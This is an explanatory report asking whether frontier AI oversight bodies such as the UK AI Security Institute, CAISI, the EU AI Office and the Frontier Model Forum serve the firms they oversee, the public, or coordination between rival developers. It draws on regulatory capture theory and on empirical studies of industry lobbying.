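# Whom Frontier AI Oversight Bodies Serve: Firms, the Public or Coordination

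## What frontier AI oversight bodies are and what it means to serve someone

A frontier AI oversight body is an organisation that watches over frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It stands outside a developer's management and sets standards for the developer, tests or audits its models and procedures, or has the power to sanction it. Nearly all these bodies date from 2023 or later. Governments set up some, companies set up others, and a few exist so far only as announcements or bills.

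People hold three main views on whom these bodies are designed to serve. Some say they serve the firms they oversee, by giving them rules they can accept and an endorsement. Others say they serve the public, which has few other ways to check safety claims about a product that its maker understands far better than anyone else. A third group says they meet a need the developers share, because each company might take more precautions if it could count on its rivals to do the same, and an outside body can give it that assurance.

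The first answer draws on the idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain demanding rules that keep out smaller or newer rivals. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, objects to corporations using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would form an anti-competitive "moat". In corrosive capture, firms obtain weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules at all. Because capture can produce either strict or weak rules, a rule's strictness alone doesn't show whether capture has occurred.

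The words "by that industry's own efforts" matter because a government can regulate lightly for its own reasons. A Bloomberg columnist, in a piece Mint carried in September 2026, observed that OpenAI wanted to report its models' misbehaviour to the US government, and that Washington was not listening to the AI firms' warnings. Light regulation of that sort is capture only if the firms also worked to get it in some other way.

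On the public-interest account, an oversight body exists to correct harms that markets leave uncorrected, and people can build one that does so. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicines, which drug companies must test in clinical trials under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration established. She thinks the existing American arrangements for AI fall well short of this, so one can hold the public-interest account and still think poorly of the existing bodies.

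On the coordination account, an oversight body exists to let rival developers take precautions that none would take alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to "pace the frontier" of AI development together. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, he has also noted that talks about doing so could breach antitrust law, which bars collusion between competitors, unless the government grants a narrow waiver.

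### Six kinds of body

| Kind | Example | Founder | Task | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | UK and US governments, 2023 | Test models and study their risks | None; developers give access voluntarily |
| Statutory supervisor | EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024 | Supervise providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Can demand information; the Commission can fine |
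| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Develop best practice, fund research, share warnings | None |
| Audited self-regulation | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) | US President and six companies, 2026 | Have outsiders check each company's own controls | None |
| Licensed private overseer | The design in California's bill SB 813 | State legislators | Certify developers | Rests on the state's licence |
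| Scientific panel | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Assess the evidence on AI for governments | None |

The British government presented its testing institute in November 2023 in a booklet, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The minister in charge renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He told the UK Parliament that its staff worked on serious risks with security implications, and that questions of bias and free speech belonged elsewhere in his department. The institute describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments "so they can keep the public safe". It cannot order a developer to do anything. The columnist in Mint, who wants it to have more power, concedes that it has no policing role and that its dealings with the companies are voluntary.

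Its American counterpart has changed names twice. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, and became CAISI in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" Reshapes US AI Governance, Sparks Controversy* describes that change as a shift towards American competitiveness and foreign threats and away from constraining the industry. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported. By late November the agency's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, used the new name, though CAISI remains the familiar one. The work has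 stayed voluntary. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with earlier partners, which Hatheway names as Anthropic and OpenAI.

A statutory supervisor gets its powers from law, so it does not need the developer's consent. The EU AI Office is the existing example. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for another, a regulator for frontier AI companies backed by "significant penalties", and gave the country's AI Safety Institute the separate job of supplying technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that the announcement came with no draft legislation, no starting date and no threshold for which companies the regulator would cover.

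Four AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum and announced it on 26 July 2023, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, some months before either government had its institute. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page of June 2025 lists those six companies, and its news list shows no later additions up to September 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the Forum's three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on severe risks, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Applicants must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. They must also have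 a track record of safety, demonstrated through documentation, review processes and research, and a clear intention to contribute to the Forum's work. The first condition excludes small developers by design. They lose information and influence as a result, but they can still enter the market because a company doesn't need to be a member to sell a model.

Under audited self-regulation, companies police themselves and an outsider checks how well they do it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. It is a one-page document, not an oversight body; each company's outside auditor and a committee of its board do the overseeing. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) lists Microsoft's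 chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who came to the White House that day but did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but have not joined the Accord, while Nvidia and xAI have signed the Accord but do not belong to the Forum. A claim that a body serves "the firms" should therefore specify which ones.

A licensed private overseer is a private organisation that a government authorises to certify or audit developers. California has considered this idea most fully. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports on later, more ambitious proposals there, from November 2026, that include independent monitors for AI laboratories. The UN panel, by contrast, barely fits the definition of an oversight body because it neither tests models nor sets rules, but the table includes it because governments that do set rules may rely on its findings.

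Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would be a self-regulatory organisation. An industry runs or funds such an organisation to set and enforce rules for its own members. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

### Four meanings of "serve"

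Much of the disagreement over whom these bodies serve comes from different meanings of "serve". Someone who claims that a body serves the firms may be talking about what its founders intended. The evidence for this is in founding documents, speeches and the record of who asked for the body. It is weak evidence, because founders seldom announce a selfish purpose and because the people who later control a body may want something different from it. CAISI, for example, has stayed in NIST through two administrations that wanted different things from it.

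The claim may instead be about what a body's design rewards. A testing institute that needs a developer's permission to see new models has a reason not to offend that developer, however public-spirited its staff are. A body with a fixed state budget and a legal right of access doesn't have that reason, though it may have others, for example if a minister wants AI investment. A body's design puts steady pressure on the people in it, but they can resist it.

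Another sign of whom a body serves is how it behaves, including which models it tests, what it publishes, and whether it ever embarrasses a powerful company. Only a body that has operated for some years has much of a record to judge.

The last question, who gains in the end, is the hardest to settle because it requires a comparison with a world that had no such body, or had a different one. A company may complain about a regulator and still profit from the public trust that the regulator creates.

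The Frontier Model Forum shows how much the four can differ. Developers founded it, and each member company has one seat on its board, so by design the Forum is accountable to the firms. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, such as ways around the safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Suppose one company discovers a trick that makes chatbots give useful help with a biological weapon and warns the other five, who close the gap before anyone exploits it. The companies avoid a scandal, but most of the benefit goes to people who have never heard of the Forum. This case is hypothetical, and the Forum's annual report cites no averted incident, but it is plausible and doesn't require the founders to have been selfless. A critic could respond that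 developers outside the agreement have no right to the warning and that their models may stay exposed.

### Why the answers overlap, and what all sides count as evidence

CAISI appears to serve firms, the public and coordination at once. NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government and tasks it with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Hatheway takes the "point of contact" description as a sign that CAISI is not an independent evaluator. Yet NIST also assigns it evaluations of the risks that AI poses in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the May 2026 agreements would help it expand its work "in the public interest", as CIO Dive reported. Five competing developers have testing agreements with CAISI, so each has some reason to expect that its rivals face similar scrutiny,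 which is a modest form of coordination.

These descriptions can all be true at once because the interests behind them largely coincide. No developer wants its model to help bring down a power grid. The descriptions conflict when a precaution requires a company to give up something it wants to keep. Suppose a test finds a dangerous capability in a model due for release next week. A body that serves the public would press for delay or publish the finding, while a captured one would find a reason not to act. A coordinating body would also try to delay the release, but its leverage would depend on whether it could hold competitors back too.

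If several developers slow down together, they could be seen as protecting the public or as running a cartel at their customers' expense. According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the pace of improvement.

Since motives are hidden and final gains arrive late, people on every side argue from who sits on the body, who pays for it, and what it can do to a developer that ignores it. Anyone can look these up, often before the body starts work. Hatheway uses all three. She objects to a proposed White House working group because executives of the companies under review would help to design the review. She wants funding for evaluators to be separate from commercial pressure, and mentions that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the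 developers it works with. She also holds that a review which cannot block a release is not meaningful oversight. The Bloomberg columnist in Mint uses similar reasoning but is more favourable to UK AISI, which has state money and no commercial conflicts of interest but needs "more teeth". Lawyers assessing the Accord looked first at sanctions. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance.

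People can look at the same features of an oversight body and interpret them differently. A board on which every large developer has a seat alarms someone who fears capture, but someone who wants coordination may think it necessary for getting rivals to accept a common rule at all. Heavy penalties reassure someone who holds the public-interest account, and they matter just as much for coordination, since a company that holds back needs to know that a competitor who cheats will be punished. Someone worried about entry barriers will ask whether a small firm could survive the same fine.

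Such records are also limited, because they give direct evidence of a body's design but only indirect evidence of its behaviour, and they miss some influence entirely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claimed in November 2026 that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with a public statement against Anthropic but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. Hashim and colleagues quote the claim, in which Hendrycks names none of the groups, so outsiders cannot check it. If he is right, the prospect of a developer's money can influence its critics before they receive any, and no accounts would show that influence.

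## The view that oversight serves the regulated firms

Hendrycks's claim is about influence that leaves no trace, but the theory of regulatory capture assumes only that companies, politicians and voters act in their own interests. Economists developed it by studying oil refiners, airlines and trucking firms, decades before anyone oversaw an AI company.

### Why an industry would want regulation

George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly to their benefit. He was arguing against both the belief that governments regulate to protect the public and the belief that politics is too erratic to explain. He accepted that some regulation, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, hurts the industry it applies to, but thought such cases exceptional. Readers have come to identify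 the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control who may enter it. His example is the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but a cash subsidy would have attracted new firms and refiners would have had to share it with them, whereas they could keep import quotas to themselves. He thought an industry might also seek subsidies, restrictions on substitute products, or help in fixing prices.

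He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously and thousands of firms a year kept applying for licences. His statistical evidence was weaker. When he tried to explain why some American states licensed barbers, dentists and other occupations earlier than others did, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

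Stigler expected small firms already in an industry to do relatively well out of regulation, because they have more weight in politics than in the market. This doesn't fit the usual picture of big firms crushing small ones. The smallest oil refineries, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Controls on entry mostly hurt firms that don't exist yet, which are easy to overlook and hard to count.

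### Why the public doesn't stop it

Voters vastly outnumber oil refiners, so Stigler had to explain why they tolerate the cost of import quotas. Voters choose representatives every few years and can't vote on each policy. Finding out what the quotas cost would take a person real effort, and the knowledge would be nearly useless because one vote rarely changes anything. But a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to back a more obliging successor. In return for these favours, the industries give political parties votes and resources, including campaign contributions.

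An essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces part of this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson. Political scientists before Olson were not very worried about pressure groups. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) discusses an example from one of them, Arthur Bentley, in which a few owners of heavy wagons are ruining a town's roads. Bentley was sure that the mass of taxpayers would eventually make the owners fit wider tires, even if many taxpayers never heard of the dispute. Later writers added that if a special interest asked for too much, the people it harmed would organise against it. Olson objected that nobody had shown that groups form just because people need them.

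The difficulty is free-riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five AI developers $100 million each and costs 250 million people $2 each, through slightly worse products and slightly higher risks. The developers gain $500 million in total, and the public loses the same amount. One developer could spend $10 million on lobbying without help from the other four and still come out far ahead. No citizen will spend more than $2 to stop the rule, and each would rather let someone else do it. A small group whose members each gain a lot therefore tends to prevail over a large group whose members each lose a little, even when the total gain and loss are equal, and it can prevail when the loss is larger.

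This argument requires a few large firms and scattered, passive losers. Frontier AI has the firms, but it is less clear that it has the losers. Publishers, banks, trade unions and companies that build products on frontier models can all lose from bad AI policy, and they already have organisations and lobbyists. A catastrophe would also harm each person far more than a $2 loss would, although voters who think it unlikely may treat the harm as small.

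### Why no group wins everything

Price regulators usually don't let industries charge what a monopoly would, as they would if industries simply bought their regulators. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator wants political support from everyone who can give it, and so divides the gains between groups.

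In the simplest version the regulator sets a price, p, which determines the industry's profit, π. Political support is a function M(p, π). It falls as the price rises, because consumers resent paying more, and it rises with profit, because the industry rewards its friends. Profit depends on the price and on costs, c, so that π = f(p, c). As the price climbs from the competitive level, profit grows, until the price reaches the level a monopolist would choose and profit stops growing. The regulator gets the most support where

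−M_p / M_π = f_p

The subscripts stand for the effect of a small change. The left side is the extra profit needed to win back the support that a slightly higher price loses, and the right side is the extra profit that the higher price brings in. Because the left side is positive, profit must still be rising at the price the regulator picks, so that price is below the monopoly level. Close to the monopoly price, a small increase would earn the industry almost nothing and would still annoy consumers. The regulator doesn't stay close to the competitive price either, because a small increase there is worth a lot to the industry.

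Much the same reasoning applies if the regulator chooses the strictness of a safety rule instead of a price. Very lax rules may save developers little more money than moderately lax ones do, and they alarm voters much more. On Peltzman's account, we would then expect rules that place some real constraints on firms, perhaps tightened after a public scare, but that still leave firms better off than rules designed only to serve the public would. This makes the theory more believable and harder to test, because a critic can no longer refute it by finding one provision that the companies hated.

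According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman still thinks Stigler's insights matter but takes them less absolutely than Stigler did, and he notes that regulation that improves health or safety on balance can also harm competition. Another essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with its claiming too much. Later events also weakened some of his best examples. Congress opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and did much the same for trucking in 1980, and established companies lost decades-old protection.

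### A regulator that can hide what it knows

Stigler and Peltzman said less about how a firm could win over a regulator while politicians were watching. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole centred their model on this. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), they describe a legislature, an agency that works for it and a firm that the agency regulates. The legislature can't see how efficient the firm is, but the agency sometimes finds out.

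Suppose the agency discovers that the firm could do its work cheaply. If the agency reports this, the legislature pays the firm less. Otherwise, the firm keeps collecting money meant to cover high costs, a gain economists call an information rent. The firm would share some of that gain with the agency in return for silence. In this model, the agency can't make up evidence, but it can claim to have found none, and the legislature can't tell whether that is true.

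The legislature can counter this in two ways. Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and a favour that costs the firm $1 is worth only 50 cents to the official, because the two must disguise it. The firm can then offer favours worth at most $5 million to the official, so the legislature can secure an honest report by paying the agency slightly more than that. It can also make silence less valuable to the firm. If the firm stands to gain only $4 million, a reward just above $2 million is enough.

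Laffont and Tirole conclude that lawmakers should respond to the danger of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake in the agency's decisions. In their model, the legislature does this by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs. The firm then gains less from secrecy, but it also has less reason to save money. Society bears the resulting higher costs whether or not anyone would have tried to influence the agency.

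They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. A group that wants the agency to stay silent has a reason to pay for that silence, while a group that wants disclosure would often get it from an honest agency anyway. This differs from Stigler's account, in which influence works much like an ordinary purchase. An earlier version, *The politics of government decision-making*, expressly rejects the idea that regulation goes to whichever group is willing to pay the most.

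This theory seems to fit government testing institutes better than the others described here. UK AISI and CAISI can examine models before release, while ministers, legislators and the public mostly can't, so a developer could benefit greatly if the testers kept quiet about a dangerous capability. The reward could be continued access to new models rather than money. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) extends this kind of model to a firm and a policymaker who deal with each other indefinitely, while the experts who gather the evidence stay only a short time and can sometimes hide what they find.

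These points concern incentives and don't show that either institute has suppressed anything. They do suggest looking at publication rules, since an institute that must publish its results by a fixed date has less to offer firms than one that chooses what to release. But full publication can be risky, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could assist an attacker.

Stigler's closing advice supports the same conclusion. He thought it useless to lecture railway regulators about their bias towards the railways. To change their behaviour, he argued, people would have to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than their services to the companies.

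### Two charges that share a name

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often mean opposite things. Some have entry-barrier capture in mind, and others corrosive capture.

The argument that oversight creates a barrier to entry is that compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a law cost every developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance. A company with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%, which would probably put it out of business. The large company may even gain from the reduced competition. If small rivals would otherwise have taken 0.1% of its sales, the law protects $40 million of its revenue, and the company breaks even when half of that is profit.

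Regulation can burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist reports two examples from Peltzman. Large companies bear the costs of American drug approval far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Those reforms were meant to make banks safer, and they could have had this effect even if no large bank had asked for them. Increased market concentration after a new rule is therefore weak evidence of capture, because it may be a side effect that nobody lobbied for.

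The example also depends on which companies the law covers. If it exempts those with revenue below $500 million, the small developer pays nothing and the large one still pays $20 million. At the frontier, a developer that can pay for a $1 billion training run can probably pay another $20 million, which is 2% of that cost. The expense would be a heavier burden for companies that adapt existing models, universities, and people who give their models away, if the law covers them.

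The two charges lead to different expectations about what the companies will do:

| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| What leading developers ask for | Licences, compulsory tests and other duties with high fixed costs | Exemptions, delays, higher thresholds, voluntary codes |
| Their position on small developers | They resist exempting them | They welcome broad exemptions and may point to small firms' burdens |
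| Their position on enforcement | They want it, at least against newcomers | They want little of it |
| What happens afterwards | Fewer new developers appear | Leading developers carry on much as before |
| What critics usually propose | Fewer rules | Stronger rules and better-funded regulators |

Neither column is a perfect test, because a company can push for strict rules in public and have them weakened in private, or ask for duties it already meets and fight the rest. Still, the table shows why a large AI company's call for regulation is very little evidence of its motives. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight before they planned SAFA. They might have wanted it to keep new firms out, as critics charge, but also because they were sincerely worried about safety or wanted to bind competitors. What they said about exempting small developers would be better evidence.

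### Who makes the accusations

Many of those who allege entry-barrier capture have a business reason to oppose strict rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, question the sincerity of capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests. Their examples include 2023 statements by Marc Andreessen and his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz; by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and by Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Andreessen Horowitz invests in young technology companies, Meta let outsiders download its models, and Hugging Face is the main site on which developers share such models. Rules that held developers responsible for later uses of their models would have hurt all three businesses.

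An interest of this kind doesn't make the accusation false. Small companies and their investors would be among the first to notice a rule that shuts them out, as hopeful truckers did in Stigler's day. Some supporters of the charge don't sell AI models, including the FTC's chairman, who has complained about moats. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler and Olson to AI and concludes that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He prefers general law, such as fraud law and liability for harm, which courts apply to every company alike and an industry can't easily tailor to itself.

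Allegations of corrosive capture come mainly from researchers and campaigners. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples. It quotes Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, which concluded from documents it obtained that technology companies had reduced safety obligations in European AI rules and won exemptions for some of their main products. It also quotes the launch of a "People's AI Action Plan", published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies. The launch text claims that Big Tech interests wrote the White House's AI plan. These groups don't sell AI, but they have a cause to promote and funders who share it, so their claims also need checking, for a different kind of bias.

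The two camps can disagree about whether a clause in a law is a product of capture or a safeguard against it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by stretching its exemption for open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Someone worried about corrosive capture would see a loophole that companies made in a safety law, while someone worried about entry barriers would think the exemption stops the law from handing the market to a few large companies. They could agree on who lobbied whom and still disagree about the exemption, because they disagree about how dangerous open models are.

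For this reason Wei and colleagues include the public interest in their definition of capture, which they adapt from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and others. They define capture as industry influence that causes a policy outcome against the public interest, so lobbying that leads to a good law isn't capture. This definition is hard to apply to AI. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest, they named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, far more than any other goal.

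### What experts told interviewers in 2024

Those interviews were an early attempt to find out how the industry influences AI policy in the United States. They took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Thirteen were with congressional staff, researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and the other four were with experts at European and British organisations. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees spoke anonymously, which probably made them franker but makes their statements harder for outsiders to check.

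Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues use the term to mean steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. For instance, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. They also published their own safety policies, which some interviewees expected to become the template for later law. Advocacy, meaning lobbying through private meetings, dinners and briefings, came up in 13 interviews. Influence over academics, who often depend on companies for research money and computing power, came up in ten, and control of information, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, in nine. Officials' deference to famous technologists and influence over the media each came up in seven. Donations and gifts, which best fit the popular image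 of capture, came up in only four.

These counts are rough. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so a high number may partly reflect how easily people recognised an item on the list. The sample was also small and not random. The counts still support the view that knowledgeable people thought influence ran through ideas and information much more than through money. This agrees with Laffont and Tirole's model, in which the agency matters because of the information it has.

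Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to regulation that was too weak, or to none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One argued that developers weren't trying to keep competitors out because their products weren't yet a commercial success. That argument is weaker now that the leading developers sell their models on a large scale. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions, an argument that has held up better.

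A former congressional staffer described something between the two kinds of capture. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids further spending on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. Such a law would also limit what anyone can demand of the leading company. This version deserves more attention than it gets, because several AI companies published safety policies before legislators wrote any rules, and those policies are an obvious starting point for a law. It would be hard to detect, though, because a legislator who copied the best existing practice for good reasons would write the same text.

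Two results weigh against citing the study as proof of capture. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. None suggested that companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulatory institutions. The White House Accord and the plans for SAFA came more than two years later, so the study doesn't show whether the experts would still say the same.

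Some interviewees raised the possibility that companies might capture private auditors and standards bodies. Auditors may lack independence from the developers they assess, and both groups attend the same conferences. Companies also have the staff and money to take part in long standards negotiations that charities can't afford. Wei and colleagues present these as reasons to expect capture, but don't claim to have found a captured auditor.

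They also warn that accusing regulators of capture can itself do harm. They cite research on Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped to justify deregulating taxis and similar services. If the public is persuaded that industry controls every regulator, it has a reason to want no regulator, and the companies may prefer that outcome to any other.

### What a count of news articles can show

For a study by Birhane and colleagues, seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation. They used these discussions and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, grouped into five categories. Four mechanisms are forms of direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings. Three involve conflicts of interest, such as an official owning part of a company. Four work through the market, including the use of small companies to oppose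 a policy. Six are ways of evading the law, and the remaining ten shape research or public debate.

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The articles came from two samples that are too different for the total to be treated as a single result.

One sample has 25 articles, drawn at random from 100 that the researchers had shared in a private forum because the articles dealt with regulation and capture. The researchers used this sample to check that their categories worked. They found capture mechanisms in every article, as expected given how the collection was assembled.

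The other sample is more informative. The researchers searched Google News for coverage of the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. From more than 24,000 results they kept only Reuters stories, narrowed these down by title and selected 75, spread over the three periods. They found at least one mechanism of capture in 64 articles and none in the other 11. They counted 170 instances in total, or about 2.3 per article, compared with 3.2 in the articles from the forum.

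The gap is much wider for some mechanisms, such as lobbying, which appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. These counts are accurate, but they don't measure how much lobbying took place. A news agency reports what is new and public, which leaves out most lobbying, while people who study capture tend to share stories about it.

Deciding what counted as a mechanism was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately and picked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one in another 44 and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped cases on which they couldn't agree. This is a reasonable way to build a set of categories, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a total quite different from 249.

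The categories are also broader than the definition in Wei and colleagues. Apart from shaping debate, the most frequent mechanisms were disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, and interpreting them self-servingly. But a company can break copyright law without capturing the copyright regulator. Another listed mechanism is a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue. A government may talk about competitiveness because companies persuaded it, or because it wants growth and would have said the same anyway, and it is seldom possible to tell which from a news story.

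Birhane and colleagues say their work is descriptive and interpretive and doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs. It also can't show that any mechanism changed a regulation. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The counts alone don't establish that conclusion, so it has to draw on the wider research they review.

The counts are more useful for showing whether the arguments were for weaker or stricter rules. The researchers found a narrative justifying capture in 49 of the 100 articles. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. Others appealed to national interest or competitiveness, or proposed that rules wait until the technology matures. Nearly all of these are arguments for fewer, later or voluntary rules, which fits corrosive capture much better than the entry-barrier kind. The search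 may have tilted the result somewhat, since the researchers were looking for arguments against regulation and might not have counted a company's request for a strict licensing law. Even so, the finding agrees with what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, and the two studies used quite different methods.

The EU AI Office supervises developers partly through a code of practice that companies helped to draft. Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. Corrosive capture would produce this pattern, but showing that capture occurred would also require knowing which companies asked for which changes and whether the drafters had other reasons for making them.

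### Companies that want different things

Stigler wrote about "the industry" as if all its firms wanted the same thing. That was a fair simplification for oil refiners who all wanted fewer imports, but it fits AI poorly. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described efforts to shift regulatory duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to those that deploy them, which are often other businesses. This puts developers and their customers on opposite sides, so part of the industry gets what it wants whichever side wins.

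Trade associations hide these differences. A congressional staffer in the study said the associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and European interviewees thought the largest members had the most control over an association's positions. Officials who treat those positions as the industry's consensus may be hearing the views of only a few companies. Companies' own public statements are no more reliable, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly supported regulation were much less keen in private.

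Officials probably hear the AI industry's side more often than anyone else's. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with the industry. But these figures don't show whether the lobbyists were asking for a licensing regime or for no law at all.

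Campaign donations are a little more informative, because donors often announce their purpose. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz said that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy", and one interviewee reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of a new super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Birhane and colleagues report pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. OpenAI was also among the three companies that had wanted federal oversight. The two positions may be compatible, since a company can prefer one mild federal regulator to many strict state laws, but they show that a general statement in favour of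 oversight commits a company to little.

Divisions among companies make the industry as a whole less likely to capture a regulator completely, since each company has a reason to expose favours given to the others. But these divisions alone do little to protect the public. In Peltzman's model, a regulator facing a divided industry would give something to each company strong enough to cause trouble, and the bargain could still leave out everyone who didn't take part in it.

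## The view that oversight serves the public

The public-interest account starts with the people whom a bargain between a regulator and an industry can leave out. Its supporters argue that markets fail these people in predictable ways, and that frontier AI has all the features that lead to such failures.

### What markets leave undone

Some of the harm an AI model does falls on people who neither made it nor bought it. Economists call this an externality. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, gives the example of a system that helps someone make sexual images of a person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. In another example, from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company's system draws a false conclusion about someone, who suffers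 the consequences and may never learn why.

Customers can take their money elsewhere, so firms have a reason to avoid harming them even without a law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines whether insurers could regulate frontier developers, reviews economic models in which buyers pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. Bystanders have no such influence, and they would suffer most from many of the severe risks of frontier AI, such as a large cyberattack.

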